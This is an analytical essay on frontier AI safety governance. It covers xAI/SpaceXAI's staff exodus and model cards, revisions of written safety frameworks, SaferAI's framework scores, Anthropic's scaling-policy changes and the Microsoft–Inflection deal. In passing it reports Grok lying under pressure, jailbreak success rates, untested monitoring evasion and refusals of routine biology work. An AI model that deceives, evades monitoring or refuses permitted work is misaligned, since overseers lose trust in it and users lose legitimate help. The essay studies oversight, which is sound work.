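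The lab's legal identity is slightly unclear. In one document, SpaceXAI describes its name as a trading name of XAI LLC. The *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which SpaceXAI prepared for the European market and updated on 12 August, lists the provider as SpaceXAI LLC. These are probably the old and new names of the same company, but anyone who wanted to hold the developer to a legal duty would have to check. The name may change again. Musk has announced that the unit will become SpaceXSI, after an order by President Trump to call AI "super intelligence", but he has set no date (Constantin, 2026, *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump's AI order*).

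### Who left, and when

Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led research and safety, announced his departure on 10 February, eight days after the merger. Tony Wu, another co-founder, had left the day before, and at least six other researchers left in the same few weeks. The table also lists the earlier exits and the three safety leads. Its last column includes Musk among the twelve founders.

| Date | Who left | Work at xAI | Founders remaining |
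|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | Kyle Kosic | Infrastructure | 11 |
| February 2025 | Christian Szegedy | No safety role reported | 10 |
| August 2025 | Igor Babuschkin | No safety role reported | 9 |
| Around the end of 2025 | Vincent Stark, Norman Mu, Alex Chen (not founders) | Product safety; post-training and reasoning safety; model behaviour | 9 |
| January 2026 | Greg Yang | No safety role reported | 8 |
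| 9 February | Tony Wu | Reasoning | 7 |
| 10 February | Jimmy Ba | Research and safety | 6 |
| By mid-March | Toby Pohlen, Zihang Dai, Guodong Zhang | Zhang oversaw image generation | 3 |
| March | Manuel Kroiss | Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training | 2 |
| 27 March | Ross Nordeen | Musk's "right-hand operator" | 1 |

Published counts of xAI's departed co-founders differ. Telecomlive's *xAI final co-founder Ross Nordeen departs* gives eight, which is correct for January to March 2026 but omits the three who left earlier. Electrek wrote on 13 March that ten of the twelve had left, but three days later Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) still counted two remaining besides Musk in *Elon Musk admits xAI 'wasn't built right' as only 2 co-founders remain*. The evidence for the last two departures comes from press reports rather than company announcements.

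Four founders left before the merger and seven after it. Zhang did not have a safety job, but his exit matters for safety because his team made the image generator behind the scandal. Six weeks after the merger, neither he nor the head of safety was still at the company to explain what had gone wrong.

### Two accounts of the departures

In The Verge's *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, two former employees said that safety was part of the reason people were leaving. One, whom The Verge granted anonymity because he feared retaliation, said colleagues were disillusioned by the company's focus on sexual content and its disregard for safety. Futurism's *Safety Last* quotes him more fully, including his description of safety at xAI as a "dead org". The other former employee said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk regarded safety measures as a kind of censorship.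 They also complained that xAI was stuck catching up with its rivals and that people survived there by "shutting up and doing what Elon wants", a remark quoted in The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*.

"Zero safety" can't be literally true, because xAI trained its models to refuse some requests and published results. The broader claim is easier to believe because it fits the Post's count of the safety team and the way the image scandal unfolded. Both people had left by mid-February, so they were mostly describing xAI before the merger. Devin Kim, a former engineer, has since made related claims under his own name in a lawsuit over his dismissal (Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*, 2026).

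Musk attributed the departures to a reorganisation. He told staff on 11 February that xAI would have four groups: the Grok chatbot and voice, the Imagine video product, coding, and Macrohard, a project to build AI agents. He said the change was meant to "improve speed of execution" and had "unfortunately required parting ways with some people" (Oreskovic, 2026). At an all-hands meeting, he suggested that some people suit the early stages of a company better than the later ones. He also said that xAI was "hiring aggressively". He did not specify which people had resigned and which the company had dismissed.

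The two accounts are compatible, since a chief executive who wants faster releases may well lose the people who think releases are already careless. Money from the merger also made it easier to leave, since several of those who left used it to start companies, according to The Decoder. Ba raised no safety complaints in public. He thanked Musk and promised to stay close "as a friend of the team", so there is no good reason to count his departure as a protest resignation.

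None of the four groups was a safety group, though testers may still have worked on safety inside product teams. But the person who led safety at xAI had left the day before Musk announced the new structure, and the company does not appear to have named a successor.

### Rebuilding with SpaceX engineers

On 12 March Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and was being "rebuilt from the foundations up", as Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) reported. Zhang announced his exit the same day, and his close colleague Haotian Liu had also left. Macrohard, one of the four groups from February, had stalled.

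In the clearest appointment on record, Jack Garabedian, an engineer at SpaceX's satellite-internet service Starlink, took over the human data team in June from Diego Pasini, a college-aged engineer who had been at xAI for a year and a half. Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) describes the team as hundreds of experts who train Grok in subjects from finance to science. The team's work may matter for safety, though it is not a safety team, because SpaceXAI teaches Grok to refuse dangerous requests partly through human feedback, and the people who write and grade examples influence which requests the model refuses. It is not public whether Garabedian's team supplies that feedback. He had been at SpaceX since 2021 and so presumably knew well how the company works, but Bloomberg mentions no background in AI safety.

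There is little evidence of safety hiring at xAI. The company states on its *Trust & Safety* page that it actively hires safety researchers, but it names none. An undated xAI advertisement, *Manager, Safety Operations*, offered a job in Bastrop, Texas, and warned applicants that they might see violent threats and pornography. The job seems to involve dealing with what users post and request, which the image scandal had shown xAI needed, rather than researching what a new model can do. Applications have closed, and xAI has not announced a hire.

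SpaceX also bought Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, and trained its next models with it. Grok 4.5, released on 8 July, was the first model after the purchase and the stock-market listing. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), SpaceXAI pitched it more as a tool for coding and office work than as a chatbot for the public. This change of market makes different risks more prominent. A coding agent is unlikely to flood a social network with sexual images, but it can write attack software or expose files on a user's computer.

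The second of these happened in mid-2026, when users found that running Grok's command-line coding tool in a directory could upload the whole directory to the company's cloud storage. Willison's *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* recounts that one person reported seeing it send a password database and private keys. The company disabled the feature, Musk promised to delete all the uploaded data, and SpaceXAI then published the tool's source code. As with the changed prompt in February 2025, outsiders discovered the problem in a live product and the company then fixed it quickly. The rebuilding had evidently not yet produced a check that would catch such a feature before release.

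### What SpaceXAI published about its models

SpaceXAI's documents offer the best view of its safety testing, and for a while they arrived sooner after each release.

| Model | Release | Safety document |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Card dated 20 August 2025 |
| Grok 4.20 | 10 March 2026, to developers | Card dated 7 April 2026 |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | Card in July, later revised |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | Card dated the same day, corrected on 17 August |
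| Grok 4.7 | 21 September 2026 | Two paragraphs in the launch announcement |

The March date comes from *AI Safety Lessons from xAI Grok 4.20 Factuality Push*, an article by the training vendor AI CERTS. xAI measured malicious use and loss of control in its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the first card after the merger. It also tested knowledge of weapons, cyber skills and harmful manipulation under its safety framework (xAI, 2025), which it had last updated on 30 December. SpaceXAI was still citing that framework in August, after the merger and the departures.

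SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is much fuller. The company says the card is mainly meant to describe what the model can do and where it is most useful, and the safety results come after about twenty pages of coding, office and engineering scores. These results are mixed, and the company included those that had got worse, which suggests the card is not only advertising. The company's standard jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) succeeded 0.04% of the time, down from 0.73% for Grok 4.5. On StrongREJECT, a public test of the same kind, failures rose from 1.5% to 3.9%. Refusals of dangerous biology and chemistry questions reached 100% on the company's own tests, while the rate of unsafe answers about self-harm rose from 0.50% to 0.84%.

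SpaceXAI corrected four sets of results five days after publication, including those for self-harm and cyberattack requests. The changelog lists the affected tests but not the old figures, so a reader without the first version can't tell whether the errors were trivial.

Loss of control no longer has a section of its own. The nearest tests check whether Grok lies under pressure and whether it abandons a correct answer to please a user. It lied in 1.90% of cases, compared with 0.67% for Grok 4.5. Neither test covers behaviour such as evading monitoring, which the UK AI Security Institute examined in OpenAI's Astra. One reason to want such tests is that SpaceXAI gave an early version of Grok 4.6 the task of speeding up the company's chat service. In five hours the model worked through 297 possible optimisations and proposed seven changes, three of which now serve real users. OpenAI treats AI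 that speeds up AI research as a severe risk with its own thresholds, while SpaceXAI presents the same ability as a selling point and expects it to help with further improvements.

Outsiders did some of the testing. Unnamed evaluators received a version of Grok 4.6 without safeguards and, according to SpaceXAI, confirmed the company's cyber findings. The most informative result came from LatchBio, a company that tests AI on biology. Its testers hid hazards in the data files and mislabelled documents of 46 tasks that looked like ordinary research, and paired these with routine tasks. SpaceXAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) reports that Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of the hazardous tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones. It was the only model tested that passed 50% on both.

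That is a good result against competitors, but Grok still failed to refuse about two in five of the hidden hazards. It probably scored 100% on the company's own tests because they were easier. A model can recognise a plainly dangerous question far more easily than a dangerous file with an innocent name, and a determined attacker would choose the file. SpaceXAI also says it considers refusing legitimate biological work as serious a risk as helping a malicious user. Many biologists would sympathise, but it means the company will accept some dangerous answers to avoid blocking useful ones.

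### Grok 4.7's safety claims

SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) claims the model has an "entirely new safeguard stack" and resists jailbreaks better than any other model the company has tested. Two results support the announcement: Grok 4.7 let through 3.3% of risky requests on HackerBench, SpaceXAI's own cyber test, and scored 62.4% on LatchBio's benchmark.

Neither number shows much improvement over Grok 4.6. That model let through 6.9% on version 0.2 of HackerBench, but SpaceXAI used version 0.3 for Grok 4.7, so the fall may reflect better safeguards, different questions or both. On LatchBio's benchmark, Grok 4.6 averaged 62.1%. If SpaceXAI calculated both scores in the same way, the improvement was 0.3 percentage points, which could easily be noise in a test with 46 hazardous tasks. The new safeguards could still be much better in ways the two tests don't measure, such as against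 long conversations that gradually lead a model astray.

In *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, Deutscher (2026) repeated the company's claim to have set records on both tests. HackerBench is the company's own test, so an outsider would need at least the questions, or an independent run, to judge that record.

SpaceXAI promises on its Trust & Safety page to publish a detailed card for each frontier model. The launch announcement for Grok 4.7 does not link to one, and none seems to have appeared by early October. The Grok 4.6 card is not a substitute, because the new model has a larger base model, a longer run of reinforcement learning and different safeguards. Grok 4.7 is also more capable, scoring 38.0% on a test of long command-line tasks, up from 20.3%. SpaceXAI gives selected security partners access to the model's attack skills for defensive research.

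The announcement doesn't mention sexualised images either. Grok 4.6 produces only text, so its card gives no results for the image generator, and its 0% failure rate on child sexual abuse material applies to written conversations. SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.7 in coding tools and for developers, and its safety claims for the model concern refusals, jailbreaks, cyber and biology. SpaceXAI's evidence doesn't show that "our best-calibrated safeguards to date" cover pictures of real people, although a reader who remembers January could easily assume that they do.

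### What the merger changed

Most of the weaknesses predate the merger. SpaceX did not cause xAI's tiny safety team, the late publication of its Grok 4 results or the loss of three safety leads, which all came before SpaceX was involved. The image scandal was also more than a month old when Musk announced the deal.

It is harder to tell whether the merger caused Ba's exit. He left so soon after the deal that the two are probably connected, if only because people often leave once a merger has turned their shares into money. But founders had been leaving since 2024, and Musk was dissatisfied with how xAI worked, which would have been a reason for a shake-up even without the merger. The merger most clearly affected staffing and products. SpaceX supplied at least one manager from its own staff, and its purchase of Cursor gave Grok a large new use in software development.

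Defenders of the merger could credit it with the improvement in model cards, which came out sooner and were longer. A large company preparing to list its shares has lawyers who care about published statements, and businesses that buy coding tools ask for documentation. However, California's law and European rules were pushing developers to publish more in the same months, so an independent xAI might have improved just as much. The missing card for Grok 4.7 also suggests that the improvement depended on the choices of whoever prepared each launch.

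Outsiders can compare the published scores from one model to the next, and LatchBio's work shows that they can sometimes check them, but they can't see how many people now work on safety at SpaceXAI, who leads them or how early they get to test a model. SpaceXAI does not report who approved Grok 4.6 or 4.7, or whether anyone objected. Under the four-part test of Rosenbacke and colleagues, SpaceXAI would fail the first requirement, a named person, as OpenAI did. But OpenAI at least had a known head of safety and a known advisory group that could pass on a warning. Musk is the only person at SpaceXAI whose power to stop a release is publicly evident. A tester with bad news about the next Grok would need a way to reach him, which X's safety staff seem to have lacked in 2025.

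## Written safety frameworks and how companies revise them

In its safety framework of December 2025, xAI allowed employees to report breaches anonymously and promised to protect them from retaliation. It left that promise out of the version that took effect on 30 June 2026, almost five months after the merger.

Companies write safety frameworks partly so that safety practice does not depend on who holds which job. A new head of safety and the public can both read the commitments her predecessor persuaded the company to make, although the company can usually revise them.

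### What a framework has to contain

Suppose a head of safety thinks that no model able to help a novice make nerve gas should be sold without strong filters. For that rule to outlast her time at the company, the framework has to include chemical weapons among the risks the company tests for. It has to set a threshold, ideally a test result, at which a model counts as able to help, and describe the filters that would make such a model acceptable to sell. It also has to name someone to judge whether the threshold has been reached and whether the filters are good enough. Finally, it has to specify who can change any of this and how soon the public must be told of a change.

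*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by six researchers at SaferAI, describes a stricter approach based on practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A company first states the most risk it will accept, for example as a number of deaths. It then measures how dangerous its AI model is and how well its safeguards work. Once the danger passes a set level, the safeguards must also reach a set level, and the company pauses if they don't.

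Written rules also let staff check their own compliance. Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months. In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The reason was fair, but nobody outside the company had to agree to the change. California's law can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, but not for ignoring a commitment it has already removed from that framework.

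### Three versions of xAI's framework

xAI (2025) published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised an update within three months. The update took six, and xAI dated it 20 August 2025. xAI revised the text on 30 December, and xAI then replaced it with the June 2026 version. The table compares the three finished texts. MASK, which appears in it, is a test of honesty that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie.

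| | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Malicious use (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks); loss of control | Same | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation |
| Size of catastrophe | Over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | California's definition: over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No figure |
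| Limit on dangerous biology and chemistry answers | Under 1 in 20 restricted queries | Same | No figure |
| Limit on dishonesty | Under 1 in 2 on MASK | Same | No figure |
| Named tests | Four of dangerous knowledge or skills; MASK; a test for flattery | Same | None |
| Timing of assessment | No fixed interval | Reviews before release and before wide internal use | Full assessment at least yearly; smaller ones may follow serious incidents or updates |
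| Release rule | Benefits may outweigh the risk shown by a test | Same | Proceed only if xAI finds the risk acceptable |
| Staff reports | Anonymous, with protection from retaliation | Same | "Employee escalation" helps to detect incidents; no promise of protection |
| Checking compliance | Regular review | Regular review; audits by "risk owners" | Legal and compliance reviews |

xAI used the December revision mainly to fit the framework to California's law. It took over the law's definition of a catastrophe and gave more duties to its risk owners, unnamed people who are each responsible for reducing particular risks. They had to audit whether the company followed the framework and watch for critical incidents through testing, automatic alerts and public comments on X. If xAI learned of an imminent threat, it "may" notify the police, cut off users' accounts, shut the system down for a time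 or investigate afterwards. The same section confirmed that staff could take concerns about imminent threats to government agencies.

In the two-sentence governance section of the June text, xAI says it maintains internal structures designed to meet the law, manages risks, and conducts continuing legal and compliance reviews. The section on incidents still mentions risk owners, but not the audits. Dropping the audits may not matter much, since people are poor auditors of their own work and a compliance department could be more independent. The list of responses no longer mentions the police or government agencies, though xAI now promises to give the authorities incident reports when the law requires it.

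Some of the June changes are improvements. xAI removed the clause that let expected benefits outweigh a bad test result. It now includes insiders and state-sponsored hackers among the people its security has to stop. Before, it claimed only to keep out thieves without state backing. The list of risk domains grew less than it appears to in the table, because xAI already treated weapons and cyberattacks as forms of malicious use. Only harmful manipulation, the large-scale misuse of a model's power to persuade, is new.

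xAI's rule is to proceed only if the risk is acceptable, but xAI doesn't define "acceptable". With a definition, this would be the strongest sentence in any of the versions. xAI mentions thresholds, risk tiers and safety margins in the June text but doesn't state what they are, so outsiders can't tell whether a release broke the rule.

The limits that xAI removed were lenient. If each restricted question had an independent 1 in 20 chance of being answered, a user who asked 14 would have a better than even chance of getting at least one answer. Real refusals are not independent, since a model that refuses a question once will probably refuse it again. The ailabwatch blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment", meaning a model that pursues disastrous aims of its own. The post also complained that xAI had not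 disclosed whether it met the 1 in 20 limit, and called both limits "near-meaningless".

Test results from 2026 support this. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), published under the December version of the company's framework, reports that the model complied with almost no harmful chat requests, and with at most 2% when users tried jailbreaks. It complied 30% of the time on AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will carry out harmful tasks rather than talk about them, but xAI had set no limit for that test. Grok 4.6 lied in 1.90% of cases and would have met the limit of one in two.

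Even a loose numerical threshold is somewhat useful, because readers can compare it with a model card and notice when the company changes it.

### Why xAI may have changed the text

The merger is one possible cause, because SpaceX listed its shares at about the time the June text took effect, and lawyers preparing a listing may dislike precise promises that somebody could later hold against the company. That is a guess from the timing, and European rules explain at least as much. xAI credits the European code of practice for its four risk domains and some of its vocabulary. *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample document from the evaluation group METR based mainly on the code, has similar headings. The code explains xAI's additions better than its removals. But companies that sign the code also supply their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, so xAI may have given officials details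 that the public can't see.

xAI had also weakened the framework before, six months ahead of the merger. SaferAI's researchers compared the February 2025 draft with the August text in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. In the draft, xAI committed to letting outside testers attack its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately of an imminent threat. By August it "may" notify them, and the commitment to outside testing had gone. The draft had also contained limits on dangerous capabilities. Grok 4, which went on sale in July, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, and xAI left them out of the final version in August.

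None of this proves that testing at the company got worse. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card although it had committed to sharing test results, and SpaceXAI published one of its fullest cards in August 2026, when the framework no longer contained any numbers. SpaceXAI was still citing the December text that month, so it is unclear which version its testers follow.

### How SaferAI scored twelve frameworks

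In December 2025 the same SaferAI researchers scored how much twelve companies commit to in their written frameworks. They used 65 criteria, each scored from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and gave "we may consider" a lower score than "we will". The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas. One researcher scored three areas, another scored the fourth, governance, and two others checked all the results for consistency.

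| Company | Governance | Treating risks | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
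| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |

The scores are low partly because companies are measured against industries such as aviation, which have had decades to develop their practices. But a company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. The gap is widest in governance, where the best existing practices would score 75% and the median is 20%. Most companies could therefore raise their scores considerably by adopting commitments that other companies have already made.

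Ten of the twelve frameworks scored at least 50% for describing how the company decides whether to release a model. They contain much less that would constrain that decision. Most companies used wording that left pausing to their discretion, seven did not commit to internal audits, and the median score for measures against loss of control was 6%.

The researchers graded the companies' written commitments but did not assess their quality. xAI tied with Anthropic on risk analysis, probably helped by numerical limits that xAI's critics considered almost worthless. The researchers disclose that SaferAI also helped to write G42's framework, which came third. Scores also go out of date as companies change their policies. xAI earned 75%, one of its best marks, for its promises to staff who report problems, but has since deleted those promises. Anthropic came first with a policy that it replaced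 two months later.

### Limits that depend on competitors

Google DeepMind also revised its framework during the study. Version 2.0 named three internal councils that might review a decision, while version 3.0 refers only to an "appropriate governance function". The vaguer wording doesn't need updating after a reorganisation, but staff and outsiders can't tell from it who is responsible. Google DeepMind also made a threshold less precise. Under version 2.0, AI that sped up AI research was dangerous if it accelerated progress substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024, but version 3.0 makes the comparison with "historical rates".

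Version 3.0 of its framework also lets Google DeepMind justify releasing a model on the grounds that it adds little risk beyond what competitors' models already pose. In the framework the researchers scored, Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic attack, so Meta's model may not meet it if a rival's model can already help with the attack.

The reasoning behind such clauses is sensible, because withholding a model protects nobody if an equally dangerous one is already on sale. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued that fixed thresholds can put careful companies at a disadvantage. But small increases in risk compound. If five labs release models in turn, each accepting 5% more risk than the most dangerous model already on the market, the fifth model is about 28% riskier than the most dangerous one available before the first release.

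OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a firmer rule, the halt at Critical described earlier, but it leaves out the staff time that the company's first framework included for finding kinds of risk nobody had listed yet. By late 2025, no company in the study had a real commitment to look for such risks.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic described its policy in May 2025 as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate protection. GovAI calls this a commitment to pause. Anthropic dropped this commitment as a general rule in version 3.0 in February 2026, when it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. It recommends that the developer of an AI that could dramatically speed up AI research make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plans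 for that case include ambitious security research, central records of its AI development and regular tests of the model's behaviour. These plans consist mostly of work that Anthropic could complete without meeting its own recommendation.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave unclear results, and stronger models are out before such trials end. The US government had lost interest in regulation. Later models would also need some protection that no single company could provide. The research institute RAND describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to guarantee compliance,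 but says it chose to be open about the problem instead.

Anthropic mainly argues that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its influence and its chance to do safety research. It concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who made the same argument to TIME, saying that it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

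Critics replied that a safety promise matters most when it is hard to keep. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would rely on arguments that it found reasonable itself. He added that Anthropic had already changed some requirements when they were inconvenient. A revision from May 2025 fits this complaint. That month, Anthropic first had to apply its stricter security standard, and it narrowed the standard so that protection against sophisticated insiders was no longer required. Anthropic said the danger came mostly from large numbers of users getting round a model's safeguards, and much less from the few employees able to steal the model.

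*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors did not make similar commitments. SaferAI's researchers confirm this, since the old text let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor without such safeguards had already created the danger. They also credit Anthropic with explaining the rewrite at length, which xAI and Google DeepMind had not done for their own rewrites.

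The defence is right about the wording, but the post also admits that readers could easily get the impression of a binding promise. That impression put some pressure on Anthropic to keep to the policy, because a company that breaks what looks like a firm promise has to explain itself in public, as Anthropic did in February. Anthropic promises less in the new text, so it will have less to explain if it goes ahead.

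### When Anthropic would still have to wait

Two firm commitments to delay remain. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and clearly leads the field, it must delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained or until it loses the lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic must delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither commitment applies when Anthropic is in a close race with a careless rival, which is when a pause would set it back most. Version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic may also pause in other cases, and Anthropic says it "would strongly consider" doing so.

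Much therefore depends on what counts as highly capable. The February text set the bar at AI that could compress two years of earlier progress into one. Readers found this ambiguous, and in April Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of overall progress, not the productivity of researchers. Because progress compounds, a field whose effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year would have to grow 81-fold (nine times nine) in a year to meet the bar. In July Anthropic added that a model does not cross the threshold if progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. This change fits Anthropic's aim of identifying when AI's improvement of itself starts to accelerate, but it also means that AI could be doing most of a lab's research without triggering either duty to delay.

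The other revisions of 2026 strengthened some commitments and weakened others. In April Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. In July it stopped requiring that everyone with regular clearance receive the completely unredacted report and set a minimum of 200 staff instead, citing the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a section on the policy changes since the previous report, so readers don't have to compare versions line by line.

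There is also some evidence that goals can prompt work even when there is no penalty for missing them. By January 2027, Anthropic aimed to have an internal method that would match the hundreds of outsiders it pays to find jailbreaks. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished this work in October. However, Anthropic assessed its own work and had chosen a goal it thought it could reach.

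An early test of the new policy came on 30 November 2026, when Dario Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the pause will last six weeks, though Amodei may extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Anthropic's shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), although the company was facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been its allies.

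Anthropic held back a model nine months after giving up its general promise to pause. That supports its claim that it didn't need the old rule in order to act, but is weaker evidence that the policy caused the delay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the company's steps "voluntary and unilateral". He still considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The policy may have played some part, as Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary, relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of it just before its stock-market listing.

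The delay has not led to a new rule so far. When Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December, it still listed the July version as current. Under that version, Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer can normally end the delay without anyone else's approval.

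## Hiring the staff and licensing the models instead of buying the company

When SpaceX absorbed xAI, the lab's safety framework and the people who applied it started out under the same owner. A licence-and-hire deal separates them, because the larger company hires the people without buying the lab.

### How the deal works

Microsoft's deal with Inflection AI in March 2024 is unusually well documented because the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated it. Inflection, founded in 2022, trained its own models and offered Pi, a chatbot designed as a friendly companion. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) sets out the agreements, which worked roughly as follows:

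1. Microsoft paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any legal claims over the hiring of Inflection's staff. It made no job offers until it had this waiver.
2. It offered jobs to all the employees, and almost all accepted. Mustafa Suleyman, Inflection's chief executive, became head of a new division called Microsoft AI, and Karén Simonyan its chief scientist.
3. It paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology, so that the new arrivals could use what they already knew without a lawsuit. Inflection still owned the technology and could license it to others.
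4. It increased Inflection's credit line and agreed to lend back some of the former staff for technical support during a transition period.

The CMA withheld the sums from its published decision, but press reports put the total at about $650 million. The payments to shareholders largely serve the purpose of a purchase price, since without them investors would be left with only their shares in a company without a team.

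Microsoft told the CMA that it didn't want to buy Inflection because it had no use for a second chatbot, Pi's users or another trademark. Fortune (2024) pointed to a different advantage of not buying the company, because regulators would almost certainly have challenged a purchase. Both reasons may have influenced Microsoft's decision.

Another buyer can then acquire the remaining company. In July 2025 Google hired the chief executive and some of the researchers of Windsurf, which makes an AI coding tool, and licensed its technology. Cognition, another coding company, bought the rest within days.

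| | Outright purchase | Licence-and-hire deal |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | Stay at the lab under a new owner, at least at first | Move only if the larger company offers them jobs and they accept |
| Models | The buyer controls them | The lab keeps them, and the larger company may use them |
| Users and their data | Stay with the lab, which the buyer controls | Stay with the lab, which may have few experienced staff left |
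| Lawsuits over past harm | The lab remains liable, and its new owner bears the loss in value | The lab remains liable; claimants may try to sue the larger company too |
| Public safety promises | The buyer can keep or change them | The lab can keep or change them; the larger company never made them |

### Inflection's promises after its staff left

Inflection had made several safety promises before the deal. In July 2023, it and six other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models before release. That autumn, the UK government asked leading developers to describe their policies in nine areas, from model testing to security (*Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, 2023).

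Inflection's *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* (2023) described an in-house safety team that was "independent and expert" and did not answer to any product or technical team. A model that failed the company's internal evaluations could not launch. The team could also require the company to delay a launch or scrap a feature. On paper, this gave it more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has. Inflection did not say whether the chief executive could overrule the team. The team monitored Pi around the clock, with experts on call who could block malicious users. Inflection also planned to publish safety documents with each new model and to expand its tests of whether models could help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

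Less than five months later, nearly all of Inflection's staff moved to Microsoft. The CMA mentions engineers, designers and managers among those who moved, but not the safety team. If the safety team left at the same rate as everyone else, Sean White, the new chief executive, had to rebuild it almost from nothing while millions of people were still using Pi each week. Microsoft's technical support was ad hoc and temporary. Inflection assured users in *The new Inflection* (2024) that its privacy and data policies remained "in place and unchanged", but made no such statement about its safety policy.

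Inflection also kept Pi's users. In August 2024 the company capped free use of the chatbot as it turned to business customers, and it supported a tool for exporting conversations, according to Axios' *Inflection caps its Pi chatbot amid enterprise pivot* (2024).

Inflection made a further promise after the deal. On 21 May 2024 the UK government listed it among 16 companies that had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) committed the signatories to publishing a safety framework for severe risks. Inflection had still not published one in December 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Its 2023 policy does not serve as one, because it set no level of dangerous capability at which stronger safeguards would apply.

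The deal may not explain the missing framework, because METR's list shows that Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and three other signatories hadn't published one either, and none of them had lost its staff to Microsoft. Another possible explanation is that Inflection was leaving the competition to build the most capable models. Tech Brew's *Inflection’s CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025) says White's strategy focuses more on practical business uses and less on "chasing superintelligence". A company that has stopped training frontier models has less need of a frontier safety framework, though it is then rather odd that Inflection signed in Seoul.

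Inflection, and therefore White, remained formally responsible for its promises after March 2024. They were voluntary, and no regulator could penalise the company for neglecting them. Microsoft had made its own commitments in Washington and Seoul and published its own framework, but it had not taken on Inflection's commitments. Suleyman, who had led Inflection when it promised an independent safety team, now worked under Microsoft's rules. This may not have reduced safety overall, since Microsoft could give the same people more money and computing power, but any loss fell on Pi's users.

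This still matters because Inflection has returned to the consumer market with a product that Renascence's *Inflection AI relaunches with Pi Journeys after Microsoft exit* (2026) describes as a companion. Inflection AI dates its "refounded" company to March 2024, but someone reading the 2023 policy could easily assume that the team it describes checks the new product.

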